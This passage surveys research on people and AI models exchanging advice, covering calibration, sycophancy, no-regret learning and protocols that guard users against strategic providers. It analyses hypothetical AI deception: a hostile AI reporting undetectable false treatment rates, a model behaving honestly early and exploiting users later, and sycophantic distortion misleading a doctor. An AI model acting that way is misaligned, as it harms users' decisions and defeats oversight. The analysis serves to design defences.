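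At least 7.7 percent of the participants' wrong answers resulted from poor updating. The researchers calculated this by comparing participants with a program that combined the AI's probability and each person's own stated probability as well as possible.

The shape of V also determines how much the AI should reveal. Suppose a designer replaces the messages 0.6 and 0.9, each sent for the same number of statements, with the single message 0.75. People's accuracy would change from the average of V(0.6) and V(0.9) to V(0.75). The estimated V is *convex* (it curves upward), so the average is at least as high as V(0.75) and the designer should reveal the exact number. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its probabilities, though leaving the probabilities out made almost no difference.

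The method in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on the designer's overall policy. Amin and colleagues object that this assumption typically fails when people and the AI draw on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested their predictions in a second experiment, with a planned sample of 2,000 people, each judging eight claims in every condition. Accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction for all five policies. When people had to make every decision, an AI limited to three possible messages helped them about as much as one that gave exact probabilities.

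The human contribution may also be shrinking. The researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would still send some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

### Advice in words

Chatbots give most of their advice as prose, which can persuade by its tone as well as its content. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read an analysis written by one of eight language models and could then change their answers. The researchers collected 939 responses.

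Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. The models' answers were right in 65 percent of the trials, so participants would have done better by copying them every time. Participants switched to the correct answer only 36 percent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and moved to a wrong answer 10 percent of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. On average, they lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

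Some models misled people more often than others. With GPT-5.1, participants corrected a wrong answer in 25.6 percent of trials and abandoned a right one in 2.4 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 20 percent and zero, and with a small version of Llama they were 15.1 and 6.6 percent. In 59 percent of the explanations that the researchers coded, participants deferred to the AI as an expert source, which was the most common pattern. One participant gave up a correct answer because the model had mentioned hearing loss that a patient might not have noticed.

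These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the participants never saw the same content in neutral language. To separate wording from content, Cheng and colleagues had the models express a fixed set of medical facts in their own words, then showed the text to two readers simulated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. They prompted one reader to reason like a Bayesian and the other to show typical human biases. With text from GPT-5.1, the two readers disagreed on 1.1 percent of questions and were almost equally accurate. With text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they disagreed on 14.6 percent, and the Bayesian reader was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the biased reader.

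These simulations are weak evidence about people. Even the "Bayesian" reader showed signs of overconfidence in 47 percent of the cases. None of the models was designed to mislead, so the simulations also don't test what a strong model could do if it were. The small gap for GPT-5.1 is reassuring only about its ordinary style.

### Reliance changes with experience

Most participants in these experiments used an AI for a few hours at most, and they might learn to use it better with more time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent.

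The radiologists may have agreed with the AI more because they had learned how reliable it was, or because they had stopped checking it. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, which fits either explanation. Patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

A provider that wants to predict its users' mistakes would therefore need up-to-date data on each person. A chatbot with memory of past conversations could collect this data.

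### AI models that pool their information

AI models will also be on the receiving end of advice, for example when an assistant reads other models' answers for its user. Shi and colleagues tested how well two models combine what they know. They began with a mathematical model, the chain of parities described earlier, in which a doctor and an AI model hold alternate bits of a chain b₁, b₂, …, b_K, each +1 or −1. The probability that a treatment works is

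1/2 + α₁b₁ + α₂b₁b₂ + … + α_K b₁b₂…b_K

where the α's are positive weights. Their first theorem is about an exchange of exact probabilities. It requires that different combinations of bits always lead to different probabilities. Each number then identifies everything that the two sides have revealed so far, and the next speaker can add one more term. After k messages, the mean squared error exceeds that of a fully informed predictor by

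α²_{k+1} + … + α²_K

With the weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 from the earlier example, the excess is 0.0325 after one message, 0.01 after two and zero after three.

The second theorem is about exchanging only recommended actions. If α₁ is larger than α₂, every message repeats the first bit, however long the conversation lasts, as in the three-bit example. Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on the task and found, as the theorems predict, that those exchanging probabilities kept improving while those exchanging actions stalled.

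Both theorems assume perfect reasoning, and real models distort their probabilities. Shi and colleagues describe two common distortions in one formula. If p is the correct probability and q is the one the other side has just given, the model reports

1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + m(q − 1/2)

Overconfidence corresponds to c above 1 and underconfidence to c below 1. A positive m is sycophancy, a pull toward the other side's opinion.

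In the earlier example, the doctor says 0.70 and the model should answer 0.55, from which she would infer that b₂ is −1. If the model is underconfident and sycophantic, with c = 0.5 and m = 1, it reports 0.725 instead. She knows that an accurate model could only have answered 0.55 or 0.85, so she treats the report as the closer number, 0.85, and infers that b₂ is +1. She then puts the probability that the treatment works at 0.95, when it should be 0.45, and gives the treatment.

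A program can correct this using records of past cases, without anyone having to know c or m. In past cases where she said 0.70 and the model answered 0.725, the treatment worked 55 percent of the time. A program that has learned this replaces 0.725 with 0.55 before she sees it. The method of Shi and colleagues fits such a correction for each round of the conversation, using the model's raw report, the previous corrected message and the true outcome. It includes the previous message because the sycophantic pull depends on it. With enough data, the method recovers the exact probabilities in the parity chain.

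### The maze experiments

For a more realistic test, Shi and colleagues used mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two copies of a language model each saw a different half of the squares and had to agree on every move. The copies exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and a single wrong move ended the attempt. The researchers tested GPT-5 and three small models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini), each of which attempted 30 mazes ten times.

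Exchanging stated probabilities instead of recommended moves helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, but three other models did no better and sometimes did worse. The researchers then trained a small neural network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. The corrections at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds. They also brought the messages much closer to conversation calibration, so the original models had not met that condition either.

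At least for the smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, part of what looked like better communication was the correction of one repeated error, favoring moves up or left. The start was in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time. Whenever a model favored up or left, a crude rule gave down and right 50 percent each instead. This rule worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, while for GPT-5 the trained correction was slightly better after several rounds.

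Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. This helped GPT-4.1-mini but did little for GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were often overconfident. The trained correction did about as well or better for both models and needed only one answer per message.

The models did worst when they could share everything they had written. Both models that tried this solved close to none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85 percent of them when it saw the whole map. The competition theorems assume a perfectly rational user, who would never do worse by receiving a longer message.

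The experiment is a limited test of updating. It doesn't compare each model's probabilities with the exact posterior, so a failure to apply Bayes' rule can't be distinguished from a failure to understand the maze. The models were told to hurry and could write only a limited amount of reasoning. Three of the four models are small, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better. The two copies also shared a goal, so the results don't show whether competing providers would reach an equilibrium.

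### Random, small or systematic

Systematic errors explain this evidence best. The radiologists' mistakes depended on what the AI predicted and on how confident they already were. The fact-checkers leaned toward their own opinions, and the language models distorted their probabilities consistently enough for a program to learn corrections. Quantal response cannot account for these patterns because it assumes that a person's estimates are right. It also assumes that a person's choices don't depend on whose model informed them. None of these studies tested that assumption by showing people the same message under different brand names.

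These errors are also large enough to weaken the theorems' guarantees. In the medical examination study, participants did at least 7.5 percentage points worse than they could have by copying the models. For a question with five equally likely answers, Chen and Lin's bound on how much small errors can change a provider's payoff is five times the error. An error of 0.075 would give a bound of 0.375, more than a third of the whole payoff range. This figure is optimistic because the theorem requires a limit on the loss after every message, and 0.075 is an average.

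*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats systematic human error in judging AI outputs as an open problem. It suggests testing whether researchers can reduce this error by giving more weight to confident judges or by combining several people's answers. Pooling judgments helps much more when errors are random, and neither method would remove a mistake that most judges share, such as counting the same evidence twice.

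Another question in the agenda is whether people who can question a strong model tend to ask the most informative questions. The experiments described here could not answer this because participants received a fixed prediction or a prewritten analysis. The assumption that users ask optimal questions has therefore been tested much less than the assumption that they interpret the answers correctly. According to the agenda, people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and a further question is whether similar signals exist for AI models.

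### Supplying calibration from outside

If people and models aren't calibrated on their own, a protocol could try to compensate. The simplest way is to calibrate the AI's messages, but the fact-checkers saw calibrated probabilities and still did worse than the AI when it was confident. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies that are also discouraging. In one, people tended to do better when the AI's confidence scores were deliberately skewed. In the other, confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated.

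They also cite an explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, which applies when the person has information that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI advising a doctor is right in 70 percent of the cases where it reports 70 percent confidence. It might be right in 90 percent of those cases when the doctor is sure of her own opinion and 50 percent when she is unsure, so the 70 percent figure misleads her either way. The AI's confidence would have to be calibrated separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, which requires the system to ask for her opinion before giving its own.

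Correcting the answers afterward worked for the models in the maze but has not been enough for people. When Agarwal and colleagues converted each radiologist's stated probabilities into the actual frequency of disease, the AI still helped and hurt in the same situations as before. This correction changes the numbers without adding information. If a radiologist answers 30 percent both when she has rightly ignored the AI and when she has wrongly followed it, the correction can't separate the two groups of patients.

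A program could instead combine the person's opinion with the AI's, as in the calculation that attributed 7.7 percent of the fact-checkers' errors to updating. This requires past cases where both opinions and the outcome are known. Without such data, no nontrivial fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse of the two predictors, according to a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that Nalisnick and colleagues cite. For the fact-checkers, dividing the cases between people and the AI did about as well as the best combination, without requiring anyone to report a probability.

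Every correction learned from records also assumes that the errors stay the same. The hospital radiologists went from rejecting 30 percent of the AI's positive findings to 12 percent, so a correction fitted in the first year would have been out of date in the second. A correction would also go out of date if a new version of the AI replaced the old one, or if a provider learned how the correction worked and changed its messages in response.

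## What a robust protocol needs when the AI is strategic

A protocol that learns from records gives providers a reason to influence the records. Calibration is a mild condition that achieves a lot when the other side is honest or behaves the same way every day. So is low regret, which means that, looking back, a person could not have done much better by changing her choices in some simple way. But a provider that wants to steer the user can behave well while she is learning and badly afterwards, and some learning methods reward this.

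*External regret* is how much better a person would have done over a period by taking the same action every time. *Swap regret* is how much better she would have done by consistently replacing each action with some other one, for example by choosing surgery every time she chose medication. Either kind of regret is low if its average per decision shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes low regret as a kind of lower bound on rationality, because both perfect decision makers and simple algorithms have it.

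### How a seller exploits a learning buyer

Many standard learning algorithms are *mean-based*, which means that they almost always choose the action with the best average payoff so far. One of them, exponential weights, in effect applies the quantal response formula to total past payoffs. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected external regret after n rounds is at most

2√(ln k / n)

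per round, even if an adversary sets the payoffs. For five actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.025. The algorithm has to choose at random, because an adversary could always give a payoff of 0 to the next action of a predictable learner.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) show in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller can still take almost everything from a mean-based buyer. Suppose a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item's value to the buyer varies randomly and is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, for a total value of about 600. If the buyer were perfectly rational, the seller could earn at most 300, by charging the best fixed price.

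The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 in each of the last 600. The buyer learns the price only after she has bid. She bids if bidding in every previous round would have earned her a positive total, with the item valued each time at what it is worth to her now.

| Value today | Total after round 600 | Change per round after that | Last round in which she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
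| 1 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | 1,200 |
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | 800 |

From round 601 to round 800 she always buys, and the seller earns 200. In the last 400 rounds she buys about half the time, and the seller earns another 200. The total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price would earn. With a more elaborate menu of bids, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full 600 as the number of rounds grows, and the same menu works whatever the buyer's values are. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

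The buyer has no external regret. At a value of 1/2, for example, her total gain is zero, the same as if she had never bid. A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth to her is harder to exploit, but the seller can still earn 350 by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it later.

Real bidders may learn this way. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertising auctions on the search engine Bing, where most advertisers' bids were consistent with low regret.

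They also construct a learning algorithm that protects the buyer. When the item is worth 1/2 to her, she would have done better to act as she does when it is worth 1/4, and stop bidding at round 800. This would have left her with 200 instead of zero on the table's scale. The new algorithm also has low regret toward such alternatives, and the seller can do essentially no better against it than the best fixed price.

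### Why low swap regret helps

The problem also arises outside auctions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies any repeated game between a learner and an opponent who knows how she learns. The paper compares the opponent's payoff with the *Stackelberg value*, the most the opponent could get by committing to one (possibly random) strategy against a perfectly rational player. In the paper's example, slightly simplified below, the first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's.

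| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the player chooses Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, a rational player chooses Middle.

Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. A mean-based learner starts with Left. Soon after the change, she moves to Right rather than Middle, because Middle would have lost so much in the first 500 rounds that its total stays below zero until the end. The opponent earns about 990, or nearly 1 per round. The learner earns about zero, and no fixed action would have earned her more. But if she had played Middle whenever she played Right, she would have gained about 495, so her swap regret is large.

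Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret limits the opponent's average payoff per round to its Stackelberg value plus an amount that shrinks to zero. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, low swap regret means that each action was nearly the best response to the opponent's average behavior in that group. In each group, the opponent therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to that average behavior against a rational player, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

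*Low external regret is enough if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed or the learner has only two actions.* With two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. The drug regulator can only approve or reject, so she is safe from this kind of exploitation if she has low regret for passes and for fails separately. A doctor choosing among three treatments, advised by a company that partly shares her aims, fits neither case. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary in general, because for any learner without it, there is a game in which an opponent can do significantly better than its Stackelberg value.

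Lin and Chen extend the analysis to persuasion and compare the sender's payoff with its Stackelberg value, U*. If the receiver's regret per round is R and her swap regret per round is S, the sender can secure at least U* minus an amount proportional to √R, and can get at most U* plus an amount proportional to S.

With a swap regret of 0.01 per drug, the company in the drug-approval example can be sure of approval for only about 51 percent of drugs, the same as with the average error of 0.01 considered earlier. It can never win approval for more than about 68 percent, compared with 67 percent against a perfectly rational regulator.

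These limits apply to the sender's payoff. Low swap regret stops the company from exploiting the way the regulator learns, but it leaves her with the same poor outcome a perfectly rational regulator would get. To do better, she needs competition or some other source of good information.

Another weakness of low swap regret is that it may not protect users of AI who have private information. Lin and Chen note that the limit on the sender can fail when the learner has such information, as the buyer in the auction does, and as a doctor does after examining her patient. The buyer's improved algorithm suggests that the doctor would need low regret relative to acting as she does with other kinds of patient, as well as relative to replacing one treatment with another.

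Learning is also slow when there are many possible messages. Lin and Chen give an algorithm whose swap regret per round is on the order of

(number of actions) × √(number of messages / number of rounds)

With 4 actions and 100 messages, reducing this to 0.1 takes about 160,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. A doctor with 20 patients a day would need 22 years. A chatbot can send far more than 100 different messages, so a workable interface would have to limit its answers to a few types, such as a recommended treatment and a level of confidence.

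### Fixed rules and models that change

Both the seller and the opponent in the table profited by changing their behavior partway through. A sender that uses the same rule in every round can't do this. Lin and Chen prove that a receiver with low external regret approximately best responds to such a sender, with an average error equal to her regret. Her past results are a fair guide to the next round because the sender's rule stays the same.

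In the competition game of Collina and colleagues, providers commit to their conversation rules, so they cannot exploit a learning user in this way. But the commitment has to last as long as she is learning, because if a provider replaces its model every few months, her records will describe an earlier model and not the one she is using.

Memory creates a similar problem even if the weights never change. A model that remembers earlier cases could follow a fixed rule, such as "be honest for the first 600 patients", that makes its behavior change over time from the user's point of view. It wouldn't have to remember much. Deng and colleagues show that an opponent can predict a mean-based learner's next move from just the differences between the total past payoffs of the learner's actions. They leave open how to compute the opponent's most profitable plan.

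Lin and Chen's senders make no commitment. A sender can still secure nearly U* by keeping to one rule, because the receiver learns from the outcomes what each message is worth. The receiver's low swap regret limits what the sender can gain by changing the rule. So for a user without private information, low swap regret can replace the provider's commitment as protection against this kind of exploitation.

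### The competition theorem without perfect play

Collina and colleagues' theorem assumes a perfectly rational user and providers in exact equilibrium, but its proof still works with weaker conditions on both. The version below is new, although their theorem for quantal response already includes the term δ.

As before, C* is the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would deploy. Let U* be what the user would get by consulting a model with this rule and no other. Suppose market alignment holds with error ε, and that:

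- **No provider could gain more than r by switching to C\* while the others keep their rules.** Each provider's regret toward this one change is at most r. It may have missed other profitable changes.
- **After such a switch, the user gets at least U\* − η.** She can ignore the other models or use them imperfectly, as long as they don't confuse her too much.
- **It matters little who switched.** The identity of the helpful provider changes no provider's expected payoff by more than δ. This holds, for example, if it changes the user's action in at most a fraction δ of cases.

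Her expected utility is then at least

U* − 2ε − r − η − δ

In the proof, E_N is an average over what actually happens, E_i is an average over what would happen if provider i switched to C*, and k is any one provider, used as a reference.

1. Provider i's regret is at most r, so E_i[Uᵢ] ≤ E_N[Uᵢ] + r.
2. It matters little who switched, so E_i[Uᵢ] ≥ E_k[Uᵢ] − δ.
3. Combine the two inequalities, multiply by the weights wᵢ and add over all providers. This gives E_k[w₁U₁ + … ] − δ ≤ E_N[w₁U₁ + … ] + r.
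4. By market alignment, the left side is at least E_k[u] − c − ε − δ and the right side is at most E_N[u] − c + ε + r.
5. Since E_k[u] ≥ U* − η, rearranging gives the result.

These steps do not require correct posteriors, a common prior, best responses or a Nash equilibrium. If ε = 0.02, r = 0.05, η = 0.075 and δ = 0.05, the total loss is at most 0.215. The value of η comes from the medical examination study and is only a rough guide, because the models in that study had no rivals and often gave wrong answers.

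η would be zero for a perfectly rational user, who can always ignore the other models. Collina and colleagues also leave it out for quantal response, where they treat the user's payoff after a switch as equal, by definition, to her payoff from the helpful model alone. But the other models are still talking to her, and someone who chooses with random errors can do slightly worse with more information.

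Two earlier examples show what r and δ measure. In the first, drug A is better for 60 percent of patients, neither maker's model reveals anything, and the doctor gets 0.38 when she could get 0.50. Maker B would gain 0.32 by making its model honest, but it improves its model only in small steps and never discovers this gain. Maker A would lose 0.08 by making its model honest. The weighted average of the providers' gains, here (0.32 − 0.08)/2 = 0.12, can replace r. The guarantee is therefore 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38, which is exactly what the doctor gets, so the r term cannot be smaller in general.

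In the second example, a doctor comes to think well of a drug when the rival maker's model recommends it. Maker B gets 0.60 if its own model becomes honest, but 0.90 if maker A's does. The difference, 0.30, is δ, which is in effect how much less a provider gets when it is the one that helps. Step 2 loses nothing for the reference provider, so only the other providers' share of the weights is multiplied by δ. With equal weights, the loss is 0.15 and the guarantee is 0.35. The doctor actually gets 0.44.

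The proof also covers users who learn, if all the payoffs are averages over a period. Suppose a doctor takes 60 days to notice that a model has become helpful and gets a payoff of 0.35 instead of 0.50 until then. If payoffs are averaged over a year, this delay adds about 0.025 to η.

Software could keep η small by treating "follow model 1", "follow model 2" and so on as actions and choosing among them with exponential weights. With five models and 10,000 cases, the user would do at most 0.025 worse per case, on average, than if she always followed the helpful model, even if the other models changed their behavior to mislead her. This method requires knowing how every model's recommendation would have turned out, but a doctor usually sees only the result of the treatment she gave. Some algorithms need only that result, but they learn more slowly.

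The same software does not keep δ small. Two models can be almost equally good for the user but very different for their makers, and low regret does not determine which one she follows. Collina and colleagues' result for quantal response suggests fixing this by letting her choices vary smoothly with the treatments' estimated merits, regardless of who supplied the estimates.

For a user who tests the models and then uses only the best, the earlier guarantee changes only by the addition of r. If her measurements are all within t of the truth, except with probability p, she gets at least

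U* − max(2ε + r, 4t) − p

With ε = 0.02 and t = 0.05, each provider could miss a gain of up to 0.16 without weakening the guarantee, because measurement error already accounts for a larger loss.

### Limiting what the AI knows and decides

All of this relies on market alignment, but a user may have only one model, or no reason to think the providers' biases cancel. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study how to use a single AI that may be perfectly aligned or actively hostile. The user protects herself by limiting what she tells it, which also limits how many decisions it can influence.

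Suppose a hospital knows that 40 percent of its patients need a risky treatment. It scores 1 for treating someone who needs the treatment, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. Without AI it treats nobody and scores 0. Now it tells the AI whether each patient has a certain attribute, which 40 percent of them do, and asks what share of patients with the attribute need the treatment and what share of those without it do. The hospital then treats any group for which the AI reports a share of at least one half.

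In the best case, the attribute is present in exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The hospital scores 0.4. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, which matches the known share of patients who need treatment, so the hospital can't detect the lie. It treats the 60 percent who don't need treatment and scores −0.6.

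The hospital can reduce the risk by choosing a rarer attribute. If slightly less than 20 percent of patients have it, a hostile AI can no longer get the larger group treated. The AI would have to claim that at least half of that group needs treatment, which would be more than 40 percent of all patients and so exceed the known rate of 40 percent.

| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Best case | Worst case |
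|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20 percent | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 40 percent | 0.4 | −0.6 |

If the hospital weighs the two cases by how likely the AI is to be aligned or hostile, it should choose the 40 percent attribute when the probability of hostility is below 1/3 and the rarer attribute when that probability is between 1/3 and 1/2. If the probability is above 1/2, the hospital should tell the AI nothing.

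The middle option is useful only when the known rate is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside this range, the best policy switches directly from full use of the AI to none when the probability of hostility reaches 1/2. But a hospital that wants to cap its losses can still choose a rare attribute. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1 percent, the AI can make the hospital wrongly treat at most 1 percent of patients.

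Fudenberg and Liang's protection doesn't require the AI to be in equilibrium, face rivals or have a reputation to protect. The user needs reliable base rates and has to make an easy comparison between a reported rate and one half. She loses most of the benefit an aligned AI could provide. The method also suits structured data better than conversation, because a patient who describes her symptoms in her own words may reveal many attributes at once.

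### Five requirements

The weaknesses of these methods suggest what a robust protocol would need.

1. **Conditions that someone can check from data.** Calibration qualifies, but correct posteriors do not.
2. **An algorithm or interface that meets the conditions.** A condition that people don't meet by themselves is useful only if software can supply it.
3. **Losses that grow smoothly with errors.** Twice the error should cost roughly twice as much, with no sudden collapse.
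4. **Protection of the user's payoff.** Many of the most precise theorems protect the sender.
5. **Resistance to manipulation.** The guarantee should survive a provider that knows the protocol and plans around it.

Checking can take much less work than it first appears. The mechanisms of Camara and colleagues forecast the state in each round and use the forecast to choose a policy, such as the design of a trial. These forecasts are calibrated for every possible probability distribution over the states. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) shows that forecasts only need to be right on average for each combination of a policy and the action it should lead to. With 30 states, 10 policies and 4 actions, full calibration involves on the order of a billion or more different forecasts, while the weaker condition has about 40 cases to check.

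They also address sudden collapses by choosing *stable* policies. Under a stable policy, any action other than the responder's best one is either clearly worse for the responder or makes little difference to the party that chose the policy. The drug company's safety margin works this way. Stable policies that are also nearly optimal exist for persuasion with two states and for contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds, but not in every game.

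These mechanisms protect whoever sets the policy. In persuasion this is the sender, but in a contract it could be the user, who might pay an AI provider a share of the results. The mechanisms assume that the party being paid does not know much more about what will happen than the party that pays. This would be hard to accept when the paid party is an AI provider, since people consult AI models in the hope of getting information they don't have.

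The table compares the approaches on all five requirements.

| Approach | Checkable from data | Algorithm or interface | Smooth losses | Protects the user's payoff | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with a perfect user | No | No, updating can be too hard | No, tiny biases can be costly | Yes | Only if providers commit |
| Competition with quantal response | Her choices, but not her beliefs | No, it needs exact expectations | Yes, but they can grow very fast | Yes | Only if she ignores brands |
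| Small errors with one sender | Only if the sender's rule is known | None for the user | Yes, but steep with many states | Only a minimum close to her prior | That minimum holds |
| Choosing a model by its track record | Yes, if she can score results | Yes | Yes | Yes, with market alignment | Only if models stay fixed |
| Debate | Not the judge's errors on chosen questions | Yes | No, one repeated error can decide it | Protects the accuracy of answers | Yes, if the judge is right |
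| Calibration | Yes, once outcomes are known | For models, but less so for people | Yes | Improves accuracy on average | No, a model can withhold information |
| Low external regret | Yes, if she can score alternatives | Yes | Yes | As good as the best fixed choice | No, with three or more actions |
| Low swap regret | Yes, if she can score alternatives | Yes, but slow | Yes | Same minimum, and limits the sender | Yes, without private information |
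| Competition with r, η and δ | η and δ by experiment, r only by providers | For η, and partly for δ | Yes, they add up | Yes, with market alignment | Only if r, η and δ stay small |
| Limited disclosure | Yes, from base rates | Yes | Yes, by choice of attribute | Caps the harm | Yes |

No approach fully meets every requirement. Limited disclosure comes closest, but it gives up the goal of matching an aligned model. Among the approaches that keep this goal, choosing a model by its track record has the fewest gaps. Its main gap is that a provider can change its model after the test.

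Experiments could supply the missing numbers for the version with r, η and δ. A researcher could show users the same helpful answers under different brand names and compare what the users do. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,500 cases per brand are enough to measure the difference in average payoff between two brands to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Tasks with known answers would similarly give η. Only a provider can measure its own r, by deploying a more helpful model to a random sample of users and seeing how its payoff changes. It has a commercial reason to do so, since r is profit it is missing.

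A practical protocol could combine several of these methods. Software between the user and the models could remove the providers' names, score each model's past recommendations, and start a new record whenever a provider changed its model. It could choose among the models with an algorithm that has low swap regret. When the stakes are high and results are slow to arrive, it could pass on only the few attributes needed for the decision. Removing names would reduce δ but not eliminate it, because a model may reveal its maker through its style or the products it recommends. The software would also have to come from someone other than the providers, since a provider that controlled the scores could use them to favor its own model without manipulating the user.
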